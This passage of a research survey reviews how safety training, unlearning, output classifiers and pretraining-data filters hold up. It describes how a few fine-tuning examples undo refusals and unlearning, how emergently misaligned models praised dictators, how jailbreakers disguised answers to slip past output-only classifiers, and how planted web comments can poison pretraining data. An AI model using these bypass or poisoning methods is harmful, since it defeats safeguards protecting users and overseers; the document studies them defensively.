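If pretraining used a trillion tokens and safety training used 100 million, *k*, the ratio of pretraining to safety data, is 10,000. The paper compares the two datasets to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. More pretraining data would increase *k* and strengthen the pull back toward pretrained behavior. Going from 2 to 3 trillion tokens with the same safety data raises *k* by half.

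The theorem assumes that the model fits all three datasets together, but developers train on them one after another, and the order can affect what a model retains. The proof also assumes that the data follow a Pareto distribution, an assumption that Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation. The theorem gives a reason to expect elasticity, but not a reliable estimate of its size.

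To test for a pull back towards pretraining, the researchers saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning and collected each version's answers to new prompts. They then trained earlier versions on later answers, and later versions on earlier answers. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three base models and three datasets. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The earlier answers might also have been easier to predict, which would lower the loss without any pull towards pretraining.

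Their other experiment is more convincing. They fine-tuned Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer, but they deteriorated faster and ended up less safe than models trained on fewer. The same happened with positive and negative film reviews. If the unsafe examples had only cancelled out some of the safe ones, the models with the most safe training should have remained the safest.

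Among Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the early drop was steeper in the larger ones. As the theory predicts, it was also steeper in versions of TinyLlama, a small open model, trained on 3 trillion tokens than in those trained on 2 trillion. Ji and colleagues did not compare these models with a control that had never learned the unwanted behaviour, so their results do not give a relearning ratio. If models do revert towards their pretraining data, changing that data should change what they revert to. Researchers have tested this by pretraining models on filtered or rewritten text.

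### Unlearning under the same test

Unlearning is a harder case for the wrapper account because it is meant to delete knowledge rather than discourage its use. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared it with safety training in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They applied two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO (which lowers the probability of unwanted answers), to the open-weight model Zephyr 7B. Separately, they used DPO to train the same model to refuse questions on the same hazardous topics. They then fine-tuned each version on ten examples of general biology that did not contain the hazardous knowledge.

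| Accuracy on hazardous biology questions | RMU | NPO | DPO refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| After treatment | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After ten harmless examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

The test takes the most probable of four options as the model's answer, so refusals do not affect it. After further training on 1,000 harmless examples, all three versions fully recovered their scores. RMU, then the leading method for removing hazardous knowledge, was easier to undo than ordinary refusal training with DPO. RMU had looked better when the researchers examined the models' middle layers, where they could read many more correct answers from the DPO model than from the RMU model.

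Deeb and Roger found one exception to the general failure of unlearning. They taught a model made-up birthdays by fine-tuning, applied unlearning, and then retrained it. With two of three unlearning methods, the model recovered less than 35% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining, compared with at least 88% for knowledge from pretraining. They suspect that facts are learned more superficially in fine-tuning and are easier to reverse. Many unlearning benchmarks use invented facts for convenience, so they may overstate how well the methods work.

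Deeb and Roger's test can also miss hidden knowledge. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. The test requires independent facts, so it does not suit a broad skill such as programming.

Experiments by Lee, Foote and colleagues separate behaviour from stored ability more cleanly. They pretrained a small model on English and Korean, and a control on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the control's output probabilities on both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable, a closer match than any practical unlearning method could be expected to achieve. When they trained both models on Korean afterwards, the bilingual model still learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the control. Since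 all three models had behaved alike before the Korean training, the bilingual model's advantage must have come from what remained in its weights.

This suggests a remedy: apply unlearning, then train a fresh model to imitate the result. The fresh model picks up the behaviour but not the hidden ability. To save computation, Lee, Foote and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it, instead of starting again. They replaced its weights *θ* with

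(1 − α)*θ* + αβ*N*

where *N* is random noise, α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β scales the noise. They then trained the damaged model to imitate the undamaged one. Larger values of α made relearning slower but the repair more expensive. At its strongest, the method matched the control's resistance with 60–80% of the computation of retraining from scratch, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. If this holds at scale, removal would not require filtering the whole pretraining corpus.

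The evidence for larger models is weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, the method slowed relearning of hazardous knowledge but lowered general knowledge scores by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers attribute this to too little repair training, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

Later methods also withstand further training better than RMU did. In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025), the accuracy of models treated with most older methods rose above 45% after one pass of retraining and reached about 50% after five, where guessing would score 35%. With the new method, accuracy stayed below 40%. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that its technique lowered the accuracy models regained on hazardous biology and cybersecurity, with little effect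 on general knowledge.

*Erase or Hide?* (2025) shows that below-chance accuracy can be a sign that information remains in a model after unlearning. After one common unlearning method, a classifier reading the model's later layers was right only about 20% of the time on a task where guessing gives 50%. Reversing its answers would make it right about 80% of the time, so the information was still there. The paper's own method brought accuracy to 50%, the level expected if the information had been removed.

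Some researchers now train models to relearn slowly, as *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) does with image classifiers. This makes slow relearning harder to interpret, because a method can slow further training without deleting anything. Deeb and Roger tested one such method, RepNoise, and after trying many training settings they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. Slow relearning is therefore convincing evidence of deletion only if it is still slow after a wide search for faster ways to retrain the model.

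### An old persona or a new one

Emergent misalignment also involves harmful behaviour that appears after a little further training, but in this case the training data did not contain that behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code in 2025. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course.

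Insecure code cannot teach a model what praise for a dictator sounds like, so the model must have learned that in earlier training. But safety training had not necessarily been holding back a malicious assistant. Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o without refusal training, so the fine-tuning must have done more than remove refusals.

Nadaf studied Qwen2.5 14B before any harmful fine-tuning. He had the model read the same answers twice, once with instructions describing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious, and recorded the difference in its internal activity. The differences pointed in similar directions for four unrelated subjects, including code and sport. Blocking these directions throughout harmful fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. Adding Nadaf's directions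 to the model before fine-tuning made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

These results suggest that the model already represented a reckless speaker and that fine-tuning used this representation. However, blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the model may have had nothing to generalise. Nadaf started from a model that had already been through post-training, so it is unclear whether the representation came from pretraining. His fine-tuning runs also failed to reproduce the contrast that Betley and colleagues found. Insecure code led to 1.8–5.2% misaligned answers, and the same code in an educational setting led to 4.5–8.0%.

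Vetter and colleagues, who linked such directions to web documents about villains, also tested how much the subject of those documents mattered. When they fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B on machine-written questions and answers based on the villain documents, up to 10.4% of its replies were misaligned. The figure was 4.0% with questions and answers produced the same way from random documents, so the subject accounted for much of the effect.

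Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning does not create a new persona but ties an existing one to the assistant's role. If so, the model already associated villains with cruelty, and fine-tuning added an association between the assistant and the villain. That would explain why removing refusals is not enough to cause emergent misalignment. It would also fit what Wang and colleagues call emergent re-alignment, in which a small amount of harmless fine-tuning, even on unrelated subjects, reverses the effect. The new association is evidently as easy to suppress as refusals are.

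*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers another possibility, that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. It proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while preserving how it answers questionnaires in other characters' voices. If the assistant still became harmful, this damage would not be necessary for the change.

No controlled experiment has yet tested either account. Researchers would need to pretrain matched models with and without the villain documents, then compare how much bad advice each must be trained on before it becomes broadly harmful. Vetter and colleagues call changing the pretraining data this way the direct test of their attribution, but they lacked the computing budget for it.

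## What classifiers miss and wrongly block

Output filters and data filters often use the same kind of classifier, a program that scores each text for how likely it is to be harmful. When an output filter misses a harmful answer, one user sees it, but when a data filter misses a harmful document, the model learns from it, and the effect can reach every user. Wrongful blocking is also easier to correct in an output filter, because a developer can loosen the filter at once but has to train the model again to restore a wrongly deleted document.

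### Recall, false positives and thresholds

A classifier's recall is the share of harmful items it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and it depends on how common harmful items are. Suppose 2% of a million documents are harmful, and a classifier has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It deletes 19,000 harmful documents and 9,800 harmless ones, so its precision is 66%. If only 0.1% of the documents are harmful, the same classifier deletes 950 harmful documents and 9,990 harmless ones, and its precision falls below 9%.

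The developer chooses the score above which the filter acts. A lower threshold raises recall but also blocks more harmless text. If the score is a true probability, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

*t* = cost of a wrong block / (cost of a wrong block + cost of a miss)

*t* is 0.5 when a miss and a wrong block are equally bad, and 0.01 when a miss is 99 times as bad. A developer worried about weapons instructions should therefore accept many more wrong blocks than one who wants to reduce swearing.

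This formula treats errors as independent, but they seldom are. Someone who wants a harmful answer can reword a request until the output filter misses the answer, then reuse that wording. A data filter tends to make the same mistake on the same kind of text, so it can remove most of the training text in a minority dialect even if its overall false positive rate is low.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

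Anthropic has published detailed measurements of its output filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used one classifier to read requests to the company's Claude model and another to read its answers. A language model wrote training examples for the classifiers from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, the list permits explaining school chemistry but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. The output classifier updates its score with every token and stops the answer if the score passes a threshold.

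Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would extract detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and sent in 113 reports. No tester obtained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a product.

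The researchers then replayed a tenth of the testers' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and a safety-trained model to about 14%. Adding the input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. Safety training made little difference partly because the testers wrote the prompts to get past a model that already had it, and often softened the questions so much that even the model without it gave little harmful detail.

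For a version meant for real use, Sharma and colleagues narrowed the subject to chemical weapons and trained smaller classifiers. They set limits on errors, then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. On one collection of real conversations, for example, the classifiers could raise the refusal rate for multi-turn exchanges by at most half a percentage point. The guarded model blocked over 95% of machine-generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, in a sample of 5,000 from Claude.ai, and running the model took 23.7% more computation.

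The 0.38% increase is an average over all subjects. It was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so a chemistry student would meet more wrong refusals than the average suggests. A similar system covering all four kinds of weapon refused about 1.74% of traffic.

Further testing found a weakness that Glukhov and colleagues had predicted in theory. Attackers could get the model to disguise its answer so that a classifier that checked only the output detected nothing harmful. The disguise made the model less capable, whereas Glukhov and colleagues had assumed that a model could encode its output without error. On a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one such attack and to 49% with another. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded with an "exchange classifier" that evaluates the answer together with the request.

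They then reduced the compute needed by checking traffic in two stages. The final system first runs a linear probe on Claude's internal activity, which takes almost no extra compute because the model has already computed that activity. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores. O'Brien and colleagues used a similar two-stage design to filter biology text out of training data.

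The table compares four systems that Anthropic tested. An attack counts as a serious failure if it obtained answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the earlier design | Serious failures | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design (separate input and output classifiers) | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
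| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. The earlier design's rate in the table is only 0.073%, so most of that improvement came before the new methods. The reduction in computing is much clearer.

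The gain in robustness is less certain because serious failures are rare. If the final system were no stronger than the earlier design, we would expect about 3.7 serious failures in 198,000 attempts, and would see one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The testers' questions and payments also changed between some tests. Outside the bounty programme, expert testers found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage classifier, but this took substantial effort and automated tools.

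All of these systems leave Claude's weights unchanged, and the probe even relies on the model's internal activity to distinguish harmful exchanges from harmless ones. The results therefore show that a filter can suppress hazardous answers with little extra computation and few wrong refusals, at least on narrow subjects where the developer can specify what to forbid. Nobody has shown comparable results for stereotypes, which may be detectable only by comparing many answers.

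### Google Photos and the gorilla label

A developer can correct an output filter quickly but may choose not to. In 2015, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as gorillas. Google apologised and stopped the app from applying the label to anything. The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) described a test of the app with 44 images. It found cats and kangaroos but none of the gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys in the collection. Apple's app had the same gap.

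A Google spokesman told The New York Times that the benefit of such labels did not outweigh the risk of harm. Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, also supported removing the label "at least for a while". Few people need to search for gorillas, and another such error would be deeply offensive. In the threshold formula, the harm from a miss was so great that Google blocked every use of the label, correct or not.

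Two former Google employees said that the original error came from having too few photographs of Black people in the training data. If so, the remedy would have been to add photographs and retrain, since deleting harmful images would not have prevented the error. In 2019, Google tried to diversify its data for a facial-recognition feature on Android, but contractors reportedly targeted homeless people and students to collect the face scans.

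The block also prevents users from telling whether Google has fixed the underlying model. When reporters showed a picture of a gorilla to Google Lens, a more powerful image tool, it gave no label but returned photographs of other gorillas. This suggests that the software could recognise the animal, but it does not show whether the software would still confuse a Black person with a gorilla, because the filter would hide that label either way.

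The latest known test of the block is the newspaper's from May 2023, reported in PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023). Google has since added a Gemini-based search feature, and users have complained that its results are inaccurate, according to Shah's *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* (2026). A failed search for a gorilla today would therefore not prove that the block is still there. Google Photos does still block some searches. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) reported in August that the app returned nothing for "cannabis" and similar words, even in places where the drug is legal.

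### What a word list removed from C4

People can complain when their searches are wrongly blocked, but when a data filter deletes a harmless page, its author seldom finds out, so researchers have to audit the corpus to find these mistakes. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) audited C4, a cleaned copy of part of the web that Google made for training language models, in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. Google had deleted every page that contained any word from a public list of obscene and offensive terms.

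The audit grouped a sample of the deleted pages by content. Only about 31% of the pages fell into largely sexual groups, and others concerned subjects such as medicine and law. Pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people were among the most likely to be deleted. The researchers read samples of the deleted pages and found that 36% of those containing "gay" and 22% of those containing "lesbian" were neither offensive nor sexual.

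Dialect made an even larger difference. The list removed 42% of pages that an automatic classifier labeled as African American English, 32% of those labeled Hispanic-aligned English, and 6.2% of those labeled White-aligned English. The classifier makes errors, but they alone are unlikely to explain a sevenfold gap.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied several detoxification methods to GPT-2. The treated models became worse at predicting text in African American English and text that mentioned minority identities, and the loss was larger than for White-aligned English. The researchers traced this to the data used to train toxicity classifiers. Dialect features and the names of minority groups often occur in comments labelled toxic, so a classifier can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of abuse.

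In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found a similar loss when they filtered training data with Perspective API. They also asked people to judge the outputs of detoxified models. People often disagreed with Perspective's high toxicity ratings, so many of the outputs it still flagged were classifier errors.

These studies concern older models and cruder filters, but they show how a filter can remove one harmful association and create another problem. Deleting every page that contains the word "gay" removes ordinary descriptions of gay people along with insults. Insults that use no listed word stay in, so a larger share of the remaining training text about gay people may be hostile.

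### The end of Perspective API

Many results on toxicity, including those from *RealToxicityPrompts*, rely on scores from Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered free since 2017. Jigsaw will end the service after 31 December 2026 and will not help users migrate, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the tool, including 29 that used it to filter pretraining data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models.

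Perspective is known both to flag harmless text and to miss hateful text. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Later researchers found that Perspective scored reclaimed slurs as more toxic than they were and sometimes classed replies opposing hate speech as hateful. It also regularly missed hatred that readers need background knowledge to recognise. The service scored only the first 501 characters of each text, so a data filter that submitted whole web pages would have judged each page only by its opening.

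When the same classifier filters the training data and scores the model, the classifier's errors can look like progress. Suppose Perspective wrongly marks harmless sentences about gay people as toxic. The filter deletes them, the model learns to mention gay people less often, and Perspective then gives the model a better toxicity score. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this circular use rewards the classifier's mistakes. Scoring the model with a different classifier or human judges could reveal the problem.

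The usual threshold of 0.5 is also easy to misread because Jigsaw adjusted the scores on a collection that was half toxic and half harmless. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) describes 0.5 as the point above which a text is more likely toxic than not, and cites 88% agreement with human raters. But even if the scores are perfect probabilities for the balanced collection, they are too high for ordinary web text. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in that collection. If only 2% of a corpus is toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 49 instead of even, so the same score means odds of 9 to 49, or a probability of about 16%. A text would need a score of 0.98 to be as likely toxic as not.

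Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without giving its versions fixed names. When researchers rescored the prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts* with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 moved the other way. The number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models on a widely used benchmark. A lower toxicity score in one paper than in another may therefore reflect a change in the classifier.

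Saglam and Kalogerias dealt with this by rerunning every method and rescoring all the outputs. Nobody will be able to do that with Perspective after December. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, which researchers can use to study its errors and compare a replacement with it, but not to determine how it would have scored a new model's output.

### Newer filters for web text

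Developers now rely less on word lists alone. They also use quality classifiers, which rate how useful a page is for training, and rules about features such as length and repetition. These can discard unusual text too. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection tried a standard set of rules on the technical web pages it had chosen for training. The rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in each of three categories (mathematics, code, and science and engineering), or about 1.8 trillion tokens altogether.

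Reflection also compared quality classifiers on a small set of pages chosen to expose mistakes, including well-written pages on taboo subjects. It scored each classifier by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen good page above a randomly chosen bad one. Two widely used open classifiers, from the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu projects, scored 0.65 and 0.52, where guessing would score 0.5. Reflection's own classifier scored 0.91. Reflection chose both the pages and the definition of quality, so the comparison favours its own tool, but the low scores suggest that popular filters handle difficult subjects poorly.

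Neither test follows up on the C4 audit, because Reflection did not report errors by dialect or social group. A rule that wrongly discards mathematical notation as junk might also discard nonstandard spelling, but that would have to be tested separately. Reflection kept the technical pages because it looked specifically for the notation error and built separate filters for each subject.

### Text planted in public comments

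Filters can also miss data poisoning, in which someone deliberately plants material in training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text in a web page's comment section would reach a model's training data. They replaced comments in pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, with planted text rather than posting on live sites. They then ran the pages through the curation steps used for Dolma 3, an open training corpus.

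| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and similar features | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

Multiplying these shares gives about 0.13% for a page chosen at random. The figure is low mainly because few pages have comments. Once planted, a comment has about a 4% chance of reaching the training data. The last three filters apply to whole pages, so a planted comment passes if the page around it is good enough. Pages with their original comments passed these three filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted text, a difference the researchers did not consider significant.

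Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl amounts to more documents than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3. To reach that share, someone would have to comment on every page that allowed comments. Their estimate also comes from a single curation process, and some sites may have defences against automated posting that do not show in the archived pages.

To test whether such text affects a model, the researchers trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing planted claims that one company was better than another, for example that Citroën was better than Renault. The largest model preferred the promoted company in 52.5% of test cases when trained on clean data, 71.5% when planted text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, and 63.7% when it made up 0.001%. Comments would probably make up a share closer to the lower one, because the planted texts averaged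 under 40 words and would be a small part of most pages.

Fine-tuning the largest model on ordinary chat and safety examples almost eliminated the effect. At the 0.1% rate, the model's preference for the promoted company was 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for a fine-tuned model trained on clean data. Fine-tuning may have removed the association or only suppressed it. Graf and colleagues compared only the models' preferences, and distinguishing removal from suppression would require a relearning test.

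None of the filters in the study was designed to detect harm, but a toxicity filter would probably have let the same text through, since praising a car isn't offensive. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments from a page before processing it or filter them separately from the main text.

### What developers disclose

Developers often describe their safety filters only in general terms, so it is hard to judge from outside whether they have avoided the errors found in C4. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the subject one paragraph. Reflection says that it removed or redacted some personal information and filtered "not safe for work" content from the pretraining data. A filter of this second kind removed harmless pages about gay people from C4. The report does not define "not safe for work", say how much text Reflection deleted, or give the filter's recall or false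 positive rate.

Reflection reported the accuracy of its filters for scanned documents much more precisely. One filter detects pages on which the text-recognition software got stuck repeating itself. It has 89.5% precision and 92.0% recall, and wrongly flags 0.06% of clean pages. Reflection checked a sample that deliberately included many suspicious pages, then weighted the results to represent the whole collection. The same method would work for a safety filter, although people disagree more about whether a page is harmful than about whether its text repeats.

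According to the report, future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms, which suggests that the current filter is fairly general. Beam's score on a test of laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens is consistent with this. It answered 61% of questions correctly, the highest score of 13 open models, while expert biologists scored about 31% on questions matched to their specialities. Much of Beam's biology knowledge has legitimate uses, and Reflection judged that releasing the model would not materially increase the risk from biological weapons compared with similar open models.

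Beam is an open-weight model, so Reflection cannot make users run an output filter and relies heavily on post-training. Reflection reports that, on its own safety tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests but failed to help with 18.5% of harmless ones. The 18.5% rate is not comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%, which comes from ordinary traffic and covers only a filter for weapons-related content.

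Developers have a reason to keep some details private. Sharma and colleagues left out parts of their method to protect the system, and Graf and colleagues warn that attackers could use published curation tools to write text that gets past them. Publishing recall and false positive rates for different subjects, dialects and social groups would reveal much less than publishing the classifier itself, and would let outsiders check for the kind of bias that Dodge and colleagues found only because they could reconstruct what Google had deleted.

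## Experiments that remove toxic text and unsafe images from training data

A data filter's error rates describe what it deletes but not what a model learns from the remaining data. To measure the effect on the model, researchers train two or more models from scratch with the same design and settings, changing only the data. If the models differ by more than repeated training runs on the same data do, the change in data caused the difference.

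Comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of training data, because the models differ in too many other ways. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) gave the same prompts to 17 open-weight image generators released between October 2022 and early 2026. The share of unsafe images rose by about six percentage points a year. Worse training data might explain the rise, but the newer models also draw more realistically, and their developers used different safeguards.

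A model trained without certain material can serve as a control, which Gehman and colleagues lacked in 2020. Pretraining is expensive, so these experiments use fairly small models and often only one training run per dataset. It is also hard to change the content of a dataset without changing its size.

### Toxicity filters on language models

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 language models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different versions of two public corpora, C4 and the Pile. They started from C4 without Google's word-list filter so they could compare that filter with others. Other filters deleted every document that Perspective API scored above a toxicity threshold, which the researchers lowered in steps from 0.95 to 0.3. An inverse filter deleted the least toxic 8% of C4.

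They measured how often each model produced toxic text and how well it recognised such text. To test recognition, they fine-tuned every model on the same labelled examples and tested it on new ones, so any systematic difference had to come from pretraining. The table shows part of the results for C4. The last column is accuracy on DynaHate, a collection of hate speech examples designed to fool classifiers.

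| Filter | Data kept | Toxicity rate, toxic prompts | Toxicity rate, harmless prompts | Recognition accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse (least toxic text deleted) | 92.2% | 87.8% | 49.6% | 85.7% |
| None | 100% | 84.6% | 41.8% | 84.2% |
| Google's word list | 78.6% | 74.7% | 31.8% | 81.8% |
| Perspective score above 0.5 deleted | 75.8% | 65.2% | 30.0% | 81.9% |
| Perspective score above 0.3 deleted | 60.8% | 55.0% | 19.8% | 75.6% |

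The strictest filter more than halved the toxicity rate on harmless prompts, but the rate on toxic prompts was still 55%. Filtering the Pile at the same threshold removed a similar share of the data but lowered the rate on toxic prompts only from 88.9% to 78.5%. A threshold that works on one corpus may therefore not work on another.

The models that produced less toxic text were also worse at recognizing toxicity. The clearest loss was on DynaHate, where the score fell by 8.6 points under the strictest filter. The smaller losses are less certain because Longpre and colleagues report two sets of results for unfiltered C4 that differ by up to 1.9 points on the same test. On ToxiGen, accuracy fell by less than one point even under the strictest filter.

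Filtering out toxic text also hurt skills unrelated to toxicity. Average scores on question-answering tasks fell by 2.7% under the strictest filter, though that model had 39% less training text. The smaller dataset may not fully explain the drop, since average scores rose slightly when a quality filter discarded over half of C4. The quality filters also made toxic output 7–11% more common. Longpre and colleagues found that books rank high in both quality and toxicity, so a filter that selects well-edited prose can also keep more strong language and sexual content.

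The researchers used Perspective API both to select documents for deletion and to score the models' output, a circular use that Hartmann and colleagues criticise. The recognition tests avoid this problem because they came with their own labels. Longpre and colleagues advised developers to prioritise the recognition of toxic text when choosing pretraining data, because developers were already learning to curb toxic output after pretraining.

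### Why toxic data might help

Lee, Bai and colleagues found that DPO bypasses the weights that promote toxic words without removing them. Li and colleagues reasoned that if post-training leaves toxicity in the model anyway, it might be better for the model to learn the concept well, so that later methods can target it precisely.

Their argument depends on how a model stores concepts. A model has far more concepts to represent than its activity has dimensions, so concepts have to share directions, an arrangement called superposition. Li and colleagues measure the overlap for each concept *i* with an entanglement score:

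*E*ᵢ = the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*

Here *v*ᵢ is a unit vector in the direction of concept *i*. A score of 0 means the direction is at right angles to all the others, and a score of 1 means it points the same way as another or exactly the opposite way. Three evenly spaced directions in a plane each score 0.5. If two move close together, their scores approach 1, and the third can have a score near 0.

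Developers can suppress a concept by pushing the model's activity against that concept's direction, but if concepts are entangled, this also affects the others. If toxicity overlaps with another concept by 0.8, a push of 10 units against toxicity also moves the model 8 units against the other concept's direction. Strong suppression would then damage abilities unrelated to toxicity.

Li and colleagues expected rare concepts to be more entangled, and tested this on a tiny model with four-dimensional activity and 12 features to learn. With *N* features in *M* dimensions, the most entangled feature must have an entanglement score of at least √((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*)), which is 0.43 here. The features averaged about 0.8. Features that were rare in the training data scored higher, and their scores fell towards the average as the researchers added more examples.

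### Language models trained on 4chan

For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open language model with about one billion parameters. They used C4 as clean data and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its lack of moderation, as toxic data. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan data from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, so total training data ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice.

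Models got steadily better at recognizing toxic statements as the share of 4chan data in their training rose, as the results of Longpre and colleagues would suggest. Their general knowledge barely changed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%, models trained on equal numbers of tokens scored 31.2% with no 4chan data and 32.8% with 20%. These scores are so close to guessing that harm to general knowledge would be hard to detect.

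The researchers then trained a probe on each of Olmo-1B's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, to separate toxic from benign statements. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the one trained on clean data. The 4chan model also had more heads with very accurate probes, and those heads are the most useful for steering. Li and colleagues interpret these results as a sign that toxicity is less entangled with other concepts, but they measured entanglement directly only in the tiny model, and a concept can be easy to detect while still overlapping with others.

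They also listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction and counted about 6 toxic ones for the clean model and 11 for the 4chan model. The 4chan model's list includes "stupid", but also "Jew" and "Jews", so the direction may partly reflect whom a text is about. Steering against it could make neutral mentions of Jewish people less likely, much as older detoxification methods made GPT-2 worse at text about minorities.

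### Steering the models away from toxicity

To suppress toxicity, Li and colleagues used inference-time intervention, which shifts the activity of 30 selected attention heads while the model generates text. The table compares training on clean data with training on data that is 10% 4chan, the share that worked best. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100, and the loss is the average prediction penalty on ordinary web text.

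| Steering | *ToxiGen*, clean | *ToxiGen*, 10% 4chan | *RealToxicityPrompts*, clean | *RealToxicityPrompts*, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Before steering, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model on both tests. Weak steering lowered the 4chan model's *ToxiGen* score by 33 points and the clean model's by only 5, with almost no effect on either model's loss.

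Stronger steering raised the 4chan model's loss more, to 3.23, which means the typical probability it gave to the correct next token fell from about 7.3% to 4.0%. Some of the improvement in toxicity at that strength could reflect less coherent text, so it is fairer to compare the models at similar loss. On *RealToxicityPrompts*, the clean model with strong steering scored 13.3 at a loss of 2.88, and the 4chan model with medium steering scored 14.3 at 2.85, so the advantage had nearly vanished. On *ToxiGen* it remained large, since weak steering of the 4chan model beat strong steering of the clean one at a much lower loss.

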